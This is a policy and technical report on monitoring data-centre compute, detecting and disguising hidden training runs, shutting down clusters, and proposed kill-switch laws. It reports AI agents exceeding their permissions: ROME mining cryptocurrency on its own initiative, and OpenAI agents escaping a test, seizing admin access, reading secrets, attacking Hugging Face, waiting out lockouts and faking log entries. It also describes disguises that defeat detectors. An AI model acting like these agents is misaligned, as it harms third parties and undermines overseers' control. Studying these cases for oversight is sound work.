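### What a facility records

Operators keep most of these records to bill customers, prevent overloads and find faults. Practice varies, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

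| Record | How often | Who usually holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of each rack | Every few seconds | Operator | Which racks are busy, and for how long |
| Power of the whole site | From several readings a second to one every half hour | Operator and utility | A large, steady load or a regular rhythm |
| Chip counters | About once a second | Operator or cloud provider | Activity, memory use, temperature, clock speed |
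| Job schedule | One entry per job | Operator or cloud provider | Number of chips, duration, customer |
| Network traffic | Each connection or alert | Network and security staff | Contact with outside systems |
| Physical access | Each entry | Site security | Who could have added or removed equipment |

A company that owns its cluster holds nearly all of this data, and cloud providers hold much of it for their customers' jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists chip-hours, chip types, network layout, power and bandwidth among the data that providers already collect for commercial reasons. A utility normally has only the site's total power, and an AI regulator has none of these records unless someone hands them over.

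The job schedule gives the best estimate of a run's size. Suppose it shows 100,000 H100s on one job for 15 days. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and an MFU of 40 per cent, the job performs about 10²⁶ operations. From October 2023 to January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report training runs above that size. At an MFU of 11 per cent, the same schedule entry would mean fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. The schedule also can't show whether the job was training.

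### Telling training from other work

Researchers have tried to determine what work a cluster is doing from physical measurements. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites early classifiers that recognised AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but warns that these results may not hold for the most advanced models in commercial data centres. Three studies from 2026 tested the idea more directly.

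Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine counters built into NVIDIA chips to record 1,404 runs of training, inference and other programs on nine GPU models, with at most eight GPUs working together. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a meter on a whole site's supply, but simulated the site's power because they had no real site to measure.

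| Study | Measurement | Result on undisguised work | Result on the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip counters, once a second | 98.2% accuracy across all runs, some of them disguised | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, 10 million times a second | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site power, 20 times a second | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day |

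An accurate classifier can still raise many false alarms when hidden training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of other work. At those rates, a provider that checked 10,000 jobs, 100 of them hidden training runs, would catch about 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 300 other jobs, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false.

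The site-level method matters most for outside oversight, because an inspector could install the meter without touching the chips. It looks for the rhythm of synchronous training:

1. The software cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly power varies at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz.
2. It compares each frequency with the median for that piece, so that a general rise in load does not look like a rhythm.
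3. It searches for a strong frequency that drifts only slowly from piece to piece, as the step length of a real run does.
4. It raises an alarm if that frequency stands out more than it would in 99 per cent of simulated recordings without the large training run.

A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so an error rate of 1 per cent per recording would still cause about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the recordings. They give each one a score that averages 1 at an honest site and is higher when the rhythm is strong, then multiply the scores as they arrive. The test flags the site only if the product passes 1,000. An honest site has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching that figure, if its false alarms are independent.

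The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Meta's power logs would therefore be too slow, but the sensors may be fast enough. Ardestani and colleagues describe metering chips that send a reading every tenth of a second to the rack's power supply, which then averages the readings over a full second.

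The range of frequencies is a more serious restriction because it covers only training steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. That includes the 0.40 Hz oscillation that Dominion's grid instruments picked up, but not Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs, which had a normal step of about 20 seconds, or 0.05 Hz, far outside the range. Kimpson and colleagues note that an inspector could search lower frequencies by using longer pieces, but they did not test steps that long.

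### Mixed work, divided runs and disguise

In the simulations, other jobs on the same site did little to hide a large training run. A false accusation is the bigger danger, because the meter detects a rhythm that other work can also have. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training, including regular bursts of inference and the cycling of a power controller, and their classifiers labelled each load as training at least 97 per cent of the time. A site with permission to fine-tune small models would also trigger the alarm, and the meter could not show which job was responsible.

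*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists splitting work across accounts, providers or clusters as one way a customer might avoid classification. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations spread evenly over four providers would leave each with 5 × 10²⁵, half the old American reporting threshold. Rahman and Tajdari point out that catching this depends on every provider recognising the training on its own chips. The providers would then have to pool their findings, which competitors may be unwilling to do. Network records could help, because sites that train one model together have to exchange results regularly.

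Disguising a cluster's work sometimes succeeds, but it slows training or requires more computing. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. In the site-level simulations, the most successful strategy made the rhythm irregular and escaped detection for a full day in 13 per cent of runs. A small model trained this way needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same quality. That model had only 30 million parameters, so the extra computing needed for a frontier model could be quite different.

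Detectors also improve when trained on examples of a disguise. Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises and retrained the classifier in each of five rounds, and after each round it detected every disguise introduced so far. An inspector will not have examples of a secret method, so the lower figures for unfamiliar disguises are a better guide for inspections.

### Does power smoothing hide a run?

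Power smoothing could weaken the signal an inspector needs. Kimpson and colleagues tested two partial forms of smoothing in simulation, filling the dips between computing phases and softening the jumps between power levels, and their method still detected every run. Filtering out half of the swing near the training frequency also made almost no difference. When the filter removed 90 to 100 per cent of the swing near the middle of the search range, detection fell to between 45 and 63 per cent.

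They did not model batteries large enough to flatten the load completely. They suggest placing a meter on such batteries or between the batteries and the chips, because the batteries would have to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If the batteries are inside the racks, the inspector would need much closer access.

How well the smoothing systems already in use hide a training run has to be inferred. Meta's dummy computation, which removes the visible pulses, would probably make detection from outside much harder, but software that analyses several minutes of data may still detect a rhythm too weak to notice on a graph. Batteries like EasyRider's would shrink the power swings but not remove them completely. Smoothing also leaves the job schedule and the traffic between chips unchanged, so someone with access to the operator's records could still recognise the run.

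### How a firewall exposed the ROME agent

Power data would be of little use for detecting a model that misuses chips that are supposed to be busy. Network data exposed such a case during the training of ROME, an AI agent developed by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba.

According to the technical report *Let It Flow* (2025), security monitoring gave the first sign of a problem, rather than the training measurements. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs.

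Staff then compared the times of the firewall alerts with system telemetry and records of the agent's training episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs showed that it had contacted an outside system and diverted GPUs to mining on its own initiative, although its tasks neither requested nor required these actions.

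The firewall records could show that something was wrong but not who was responsible, and the team had not opened an investigation based on the agent's logs alone. It needed both records, with clocks accurate enough to match them. The account comes from the team that trained the agent, but it is unlikely to exaggerate in the team's favour, since it describes a failure of the team's own containment.

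Chip counters might have added evidence. Rahman and Tajdari's data include cryptocurrency mining, so a similar classifier could in principle detect mining on a server scheduled for training. It would probably miss mining that used only a small part of the chip's time.

### Computing as a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), makes the broader case for watching computing. It argues that computing is easier to govern than data or algorithms, which people can copy at almost no cost. Computing is detectable because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because a supplier can refuse someone access to chips. It is also quantifiable because an authority can count chips and estimate how many operations they perform.

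The experiments support the claim that a large synchronous run at one site can be detected, but the evidence is weaker for divided or disguised runs. ROME illustrates a gap in excludability, because controls on who may rent chips do not restrain an agent that already has authorised access to them.

Quantifiability faces the most precise challenge. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much extra work an operator could hide behind a declared job if an inspector had only a perfect power meter. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. An inspector has to accept any total that the declared job could honestly have used, so the energy available for hidden work limits it to

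hidden operations ≤ [D × (r₁ − r₀) + U] ÷ h

where D is the number of declared operations, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy for each of them, U is the uncertainty in overheads such as cooling, and h is the lowest energy for a hidden operation. Suppose the declared job uses half of the machine's capacity, its operations cost between 1 and 1.4 units of energy, hidden ones cost 0.8, and U is negligible. The operator could then hide 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, or a quarter of the machine's capacity.

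Measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips put the worst case for hidden work at 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster than the declared one. This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the operator at once, which may not be achievable, but with one constructed schedule the operator could still hide at least 0.41 times capacity. Stricter checks, such as letting the inspector rerun the declared work, reduced the limit to 0.059. If that ratio held for a cluster of 100,000 chips, the operator could still hide work equal to the output of 5,900 chips.

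Proposals for verification have therefore moved towards combining several kinds of evidence. For example, a power meter reading could prompt an inspector to look more closely at the job schedule, and the operator would find it hard to explain a schedule that conflicted with the reading. Kimpson and colleagues mention chip logs, taps on the network between chips, and interviews with staff as alternatives to power meters, though using them requires an inspector to trust either the operator's hardware or its employees.

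### What grid planners already ask

Grid planners are already due to receive some of this information. NERC's May 2026 alert asks them to find out what each site will be used for, such as ordinary computing and storage, AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining. A site with several uses may have to give a percentage for each. The alert also treats a change from cryptocurrency mining to AI training as a reason to study the site again.

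Transmission owners, the companies that own high-voltage lines, should install fault recorders or get access to existing ones. These devices record continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution when a disturbance triggers them. Comparing the recordings with a site's declared use could expose a mismatch, such as when an operator reports only inference but the site's power draw oscillates steadily at 0.4 Hz for weeks.

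However, the recorders may not be suitable for that purpose. NERC leaves the recording rate to be set for each site, so the continuous data could be too slow. A high-resolution recording of a fault may cover only seconds, while the detection method used five minutes of data. Each site also declares its own use, and "AI training" could mean anything from a small experiment to the largest run in the world.

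The alert directs the recordings to planners, grid operators and reliability bodies to analyse disturbances, and gives AI regulators no access. NERC's rules protect confidential information and details of critical energy infrastructure, and its report to FERC on how companies responded to the alert will be anonymised. An AI regulator would need the site's consent or a legal power of its own to obtain the data. Coverage may also be incomplete because the alert's actions are voluntary.

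### Confidentiality and security

Operators have good reasons not to share everything. A job schedule can reveal when a company is training its next model and how large the run is, and diagrams and protection settings for a site's power system could help a saboteur.

Rahman and Tajdari describe chip counters as privacy-preserving because they contain no code, training data or model parameters, but faster measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered a model's design and parameters from physical signals, and other work that reconstructed users' text from activity inside mixture-of-experts models. Someone who stole data from an inspector's probe could therefore use it for industrial espionage. In Gargiulo and Kulp's own results, the classifier performed almost as well with one reading in every 256, so an inspector might reduce this risk by keeping only the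 slower data. Nobody has established how slow the readings must be to protect a model's secrets.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses another approach, in which a protected area of the chip checks the work and reports the result without showing the inspector the customer's code or data. This would require counters the operator cannot alter and signed messages it cannot replace. Kimpson and colleagues say the necessary protection does not yet exist. Until it does, inspectors who use chip counters have to trust the operator's software. A separate site meter gives coarser data, but the operator cannot easily forge it.

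## Slowing, isolating and shutting down a cluster

When a meter, a firewall or a monitoring model raises an alarm, the operator has to decide how much of the cluster to stop. Responses range from pausing one job to cutting the power to a whole building. A more drastic response does not always contain a model better, and it may destroy the records needed to explain what the model did.

### From a paused job to emergency power off

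Meta's engineers measured the speed of lowering power limits. The other speeds below are rough values for a site that has prepared in advance.

| Measure | Who acts | How fast it works | What it preserves | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a job | On-call engineer, through the scheduler | Seconds, or a minute or more with a new checkpoint | Checkpoints, logs and disks, plus memory if engineers freeze the programs | Other jobs, and anything the job started elsewhere |
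| Revoke credentials | Security staff | Minutes | Everything | The agents, and any credential that staff missed |
| Lower power limits | Power controller or facility engineers | Less than a second | Everything | All jobs, more slowly |
| Cut network access | Network engineers | Seconds to minutes | Memory, disks and logs | Programs inside the isolated area |
| Power down hosts | Cluster operators | Minutes | Disks and saved checkpoints | Storage, cooling and other hosts |
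| Emergency power off | Facility staff, or anyone at the control | About a second | Only what is already on disk | Other rooms and outside systems |

A pause loses the least work if the software first finishes the current training step and saves a checkpoint. Engineers also have to turn off automatic recovery, because the scheduler may otherwise treat the stopped job as failed and restart it on spare machines. An operator can also pause people's access to a model, as OpenAI did with its long-running model.

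Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program use other systems. Some tokens stay valid until they expire, even after staff delete the account behind them. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents obtained tokens that lasted a year. An agent that steals the key for signing tokens can make new ones, so staff have to replace that key too. Revoking credentials doesn't stop the agents from running. When Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents, some noticed and decided to wait for their access to return, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

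Lowering power limits helps with an overloaded switchboard or a grid shortage but does little to contain a model. By Meta's figures, a 25 per cent cut in chip power would lengthen an hour of an agent's work to only 68 minutes.

Cutting the network can be more selective. The Meta cluster that Ardestani and colleagues describe has a back-end network for training, with 800 gigabits a second per GPU, and a front-end network for general traffic, with 200. If engineers close the front-end network's links to the outside, training can continue while agents lose contact with other organisations' systems. If they cut the back-end network, a synchronous job freezes the next time its GPUs need to exchange data. In either case, they should leave the logging system, cooling controls and power controller connected, since Meta's servers drop to a safe power limit when they lose the controller's heartbeat.

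An orderly shutdown lets each server finish writing its files, but it relies on an operating system that an intruder may control. Most servers also have a small management computer that can switch them off without using the operating system, though this erases whatever was in memory.

Emergency power off is meant to protect people from fire, flooding and electric shock. It has to disconnect the UPS batteries as well as the grid supply. Cutting only the grid supply may only start the backup generators. To stop the chips, staff have to switch off the hosts or open the breakers between the backup supply and the racks.

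### Why the order matters

A host's memory holds its running programs, open connections, decryption keys and often an agent's recent reasoning. All of this is volatile evidence, which disappears soon after the power goes off. Isolating the network first stops harm to outsiders while keeping the memory intact. Engineers can then freeze the programs, copy what they need and shut the hosts down.

Investigators can't copy the memory of every GPU in a large cluster, so they would have to choose the hosts that ran the suspicious job. If each of Meta's 83,000 GPUs has about 190 GB of memory, the total is nearly 16 million GB. A storage system that takes in 1,000 GB a second (an assumed speed) would need more than four hours to save it all.

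Logs are safest on a separate system that the agents cannot reach. METR estimates that about 7 per cent of the agent transcripts it examined contained faked entries, though all the fakes it found were small, obvious tests. Before OpenAI copied the agents' messages for investigators, agents had also gained administrator control of the server that held them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but could not rule it out. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the software environments had reset.

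Some situations justify breaking this order. If an agent is deleting files inside the isolated area, waiting to copy memory gives it time to delete more, so switching off the affected hosts immediately may save more evidence than it destroys. In a fire, emergency power-off comes first.

An abrupt stop also loses training work. With a checkpoint every 10 minutes, the average loss for 83,000 chips would be about 6,900 GPU-hours. That loss is modest in an emergency, but a planned stop avoids it.

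Cooling must continue after computing stops, because idle chips still produce heat. If a 1,200 W chip falls to a seventh of full power when idle, as an H100 does, it still produces about 170 W. With the pump stopped and the same metal and water as in the earlier cooling example, it would warm by 27°C in about two minutes. Pumps and fans should run until the hosts are off, and for several minutes afterwards while the hardware cools. At Meta, some electrical panels feed both the compute racks and the cooling racks beside them. Opening such a panel's breaker cuts power to both, which is much safer than losing the pumps alone.

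### A planned stop of 150 MW

Suppose a cluster like Meta's draws 150 MW from the grid, with 135 MW for computing equipment and 15 MW for cooling and other machinery. Its 83,000 GPUs average 1 kW each while they run one synchronous job and a seventh of that when idle, so idling them all cuts power use by about 71 MW. Storage, logging and essential network equipment need 10 MW throughout. The site has five buildings with four data halls each, as Meta's does. The remaining figures are also assumptions.

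| Minutes from the start | Action | Site's power draw at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Close links to the outside and turn off automatic restarts | 150 MW |
| 2–4 | Finish the current step and save a checkpoint | 150 MW |
| 4–14 | Freeze the job and lower the chips' power gradually | 79 MW |
| 14–44 | Copy the memory of selected hosts | 79 MW |
| 44–84 | Shut down the hosts, one hall every two minutes | 25 MW |
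| 84–104 | Reduce cooling as the hardware cools | 12 MW |

In the 30 minutes allowed for copying, the assumed storage system could receive the memory contents of about 9,500 GPUs, or 11 per cent of the total.

The third step needs special care because a synchronous job stops on every chip at once. Without smoothing, this step would remove 71 MW of load from the grid within seconds, although it is the mildest measure in computing terms. Dummy work or the chips' built-in power floor can spread the drop over 10 minutes, at about 7 MW a minute. If an intruder may control the hosts, the built-in floor is the better choice because it doesn't depend on software running on them.

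Even a sudden loss of all 150 MW would be only 4 per cent of the 3,800 MW that Northern Virginia's data centres dropped in July 2026. On the example grid with 1,000 GW-seconds of stored energy, frequency would at first rise by less than 0.005 Hz per second. A large grid should absorb that easily, but a weak local network might not. The loss would exceed the 100 MW threshold that ERCOT used in its list of sudden load losses.

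Losing a gigawatt site's 1,000 MW load at once would be about a quarter of the size of the Virginia event, and four such sites stopping in response to the same order would slightly exceed it. On the example grid, losing one such site would initially raise the frequency by 0.03 Hz per second, or by 0.15 Hz per second if the grid had a fifth of the stored energy. If the cluster kept the same proportions, just freezing its job would remove about 474 MW. Spreading that reduction over 10 minutes would mean cutting about 47 MW a minute, a rate that the operator should agree with the utility long before an emergency.

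The operator can still stop a dangerous model quickly without reducing power equally fast. Engineers can cut network access and pause the job within seconds, then let the power draw fall over the next hour.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that was supposed to isolate them from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation together give the following sequence, in UTC:

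- Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after agents' traffic had brought down a shared software server, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.
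- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests with a rebuilt server. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 the next day.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 took part.
- At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of them stopped at once, including the most important coordinators.
- On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the rest.
- On 19 July, another alert reached OpenAI at 12:03. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37.
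- On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, blocked the test from running and cut its research environment's outgoing network access.

OpenAI did not knowingly contain the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks an external process probably killed the agents that stopped on 12 July, but did not establish what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest. The Record notes that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced that it had contained the attack, and that OpenAI said five days later that its models were behind it.

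OpenAI later contained a separate problem, the spread of agents through its own systems. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by models and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised. Its account of this response does not mention copying the machines' memory first or cutting power.

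In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a host machine. OpenAI has since set a stricter rule for severe alerts, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also describes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, even if notifying staff had taken the full 30 minutes that OpenAI's target allows, the pause would have been due by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

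Whether the rule would have helped in practice is less certain, because the alert concerned unusual activity by internal accounts and staff might not have rated it as severe. The June alert shows a similar weakness, since responders correctly identified the activity but did not think it required a stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but this claim rests on its own reconstruction of events.

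Turning off the model everywhere took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads involving the model's family were shut down, and had locked the weights, the parameter files that make up a model. But OpenAI dates the end of all training and inference with the model to 25 July, and found another checkpoint from the same family still in use on 29 July. It then moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

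### The pauses that managers ordered

The later pauses restricted which work could run and did not require an urgent power cut. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of its Astra model's cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. The company's largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

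Anthropic took similar steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal inference with its most advanced models. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, then repaired the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the work resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes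 new offline environments for training and testing.

The pause ended, but independent reviewers have not fully confirmed the repairs. METR and the research group Redwood reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

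Managers could plan these pauses, save checkpoints and keep the cooling running. The chips could do other work during the pauses, so the sites' power draw may not have fallen, and a power meter could not have confirmed that OpenAI had paused. OpenAI chose to stop, but a bill described in TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) would let the US government order a company to stop.

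### What a local stop cannot reach

Shutting down a cluster has no effect on a copy of the model elsewhere. A model with two trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, is 4,000 GB. An outside link of 10 gigabits a second could transfer it in 53 minutes. Limiting the link to 0.1 gigabits a second would lengthen the transfer to nearly four days, giving staff far more time to notice. Whoever received the copy would still need powerful servers to run it, so shutting it down could require the cooperation of other cloud providers.

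A job that spans several sites can also keep running after losing one. Fault-tolerant training makes this more likely, because the software treats a deliberately stopped group of chips as a failure and continues without it. Cutting power in one building might therefore only slow the job, so an order to stop it has to reach the scheduler that controls every site.

Agents may also leave things behind on other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents kept stolen credentials and programs in a third party's storage account and ran code in a server environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Shutting down OpenAI's cluster would not have removed the stored files or the code, and the evidence on those systems belonged to other organisations. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

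Even inside the company, stopping one group of agents did not remove what it had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material from the earlier intrusion and used it to regain administrator access. A complete response must include replacing such keys, searching for leftover files and checking every system the agents reached before anyone restarts the work.

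### Testing the stop before it is needed

A useful drill would test whether staff can stop the right work, prove that it has stopped and preserve enough evidence to explain it. An operator could begin with one hall during planned maintenance. At a site like Meta's, stopping a hall for two hours would lose about 8,300 GPU-hours. If the hall's chips were part of a site-wide synchronous job, all the other chips in the job would have to wait as well.

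The organisers could start a harmless program that behaves like a misbehaving agent. It would run on several machines, leave a marked file on an outside test server and use a few credentials created for the exercise. The drill would then check the following:

1. How long does the on-call engineer take to decide, at night and with senior managers out of reach? The engineer should have authority to stop the job while the facts are still uncertain.
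2. Do all copies stop, including a little-used one at another site, and does automatic recovery leave them off?
3. Do the revoked credentials fail on every system, including outside ones?
4. Can the logging and cooling systems still communicate after engineers isolate the network?
5. Can investigators who don't know what the program did reconstruct its actions from the saved memory and logs?
6. Does the power draw fall at the rate agreed with the utility, and do the chips stay within their temperature limits?
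7. Can the job restart from its checkpoint without bringing back the test program?

The utility and facility staff should know about the drill in advance, but the engineer who receives the alert should not. A separate test should cut the grid supply to the hall while its hosts are running, to measure how long backup power keeps the hosts running and to check whether the pumps keep working.

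## Who may order a shutdown, and the case for and against

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause their models in 2026. Two proposals from the same year would let a government minister order a shutdown. An American bill is aimed at companies that run large models, while a British amendment to a cybersecurity bill would also cover the data centres where models run. Neither proposal appears to have become law by December 2026.

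### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to that incident. But the text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, which may help explain why the bill fits the incident poorly.

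The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. The company must operate the system, offer it to outside users, and have earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary of Homeland Security would revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

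When a threshold is set in dollars, the runs it covers change with the price of chips. A run of 100,000 H100s for 15 days uses 36 million GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $72 million, too little for the bill to apply. After a 60 per cent price rise, like the one in the year to October 2026, the same run would cost $115 million and the bill would cover it.

The Secretary would also have to write rules requiring covered companies to be able to do four things:

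- stop the system's inference;
- cut off its users;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The text is weaker on throttling. The Secretary need only consider requiring a graduated set of measures, which could include slowing inference, reducing the system's "compute allocation", disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists reduced computing power among the abilities companies would have to maintain, but the text leaves that choice to the Secretary. Throttling would also limit the scale of an attack more than its severity. If a company took away half the chips that serve its agents, about half as many agents could run at once, but each could still work at full speed.

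Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text is narrower, because the Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. That means one of the following:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
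- the system does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Three of the four can occur before anyone comes to harm, so the Secretary would not always have to wait for a disaster.

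The order must be proportionate to the incident, and the company carries it out itself. The company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. Homeland Security then checks compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. A power meter alone would not be enough. The preservation duty does not explicitly include host memory, which a hasty shutdown would erase. The Secretary's rules could require companies to copy it first where they safely can.

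A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. If the Secretary does not answer in time, the request counts as refused. The request does not suspend the order. The company can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill contains no rule on whether the court may suspend the order in the meantime, and no expiry date for orders.

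Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, after notice and a hearing. The capital cost of a site the size of New Carlisle, spread over five years, is about $21 million a day. A company that defied an emergency order to keep such a site running would therefore pay roughly twice as much for it, which might be tolerable in a close race. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company would find it harder to treat a court order as a business expense.

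The US House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917. In August, Lieu called on Congress to pass it by the end of the year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). There seems to be no public record of a committee vote by December. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

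California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

### Internal models, escaped agents and training runs

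The bill does not cover a laboratory that sells nothing and uses its best model only for its own research, however large the model, because the laboratory has no outside users or revenue. Coverage is less clear if the laboratory sells other models. The conditions on outside users and revenue both refer to "such technology", which suggests that each system has to meet them separately. But the shutdown rules apply to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include every expensive model that a covered company owns. Under the narrower reading, a company could keep its most capable model outside the law by not releasing it.

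The bill might not cover an agent that escapes from a test, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so one could argue that an agent inside another company's servers has left the test. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a developer's lawyers could reply that everything the agent did was part of such testing. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Lieu bases much of his case on the Hugging Face incident, which his own bill might not cover. A short addition would remove the doubt by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test without permission.

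People could also dispute what the agents were trying to do. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". On that view, only the system's methods were unintended. The bill partly addresses this, since its examples of an unintended goal include altering safety restrictions without authorisation and subverting a monitoring mechanism.

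None of the bill's four required abilities refers to training. The phrase "shut down such technology" might include a training run, but the bill covers a system "developed" with more than $100 million of computing, and that word is an awkward fit for an unfinished model. A $1 billion run would pass $100 million a tenth of the way through, and it is unclear whether the law would apply from then on, only at the end, or not until the model had customers.

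Whether stopping inference also stops training depends on the type of training. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce answers or actions before it can be rewarded for them, so a company that can stop inference can stop this training as well. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict existing text, has no such step, so stopping inference would not affect it. The practical gap between stopping inference and stopping training is therefore widest for the largest synchronous runs. The models in these runs are also less likely than agents with tools to attack anyone during training, though they may be dangerous later.

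### The British amendment

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under UK cybersecurity regulation for the first time. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives thresholds of 1 MW of IT load for standalone sites and 10 MW for sites that a company runs solely for its own needs. 10 MW would supply about 7,300 GPUs in racks like Meta's. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee the operators.

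Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a power to order shutdowns. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists supporters from parties including Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that the clause was grouped for debate in the Commons on 16 June. The Commons evidently did not adopt it, because by 14 August Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had tabled a revised version in the House of Lords.

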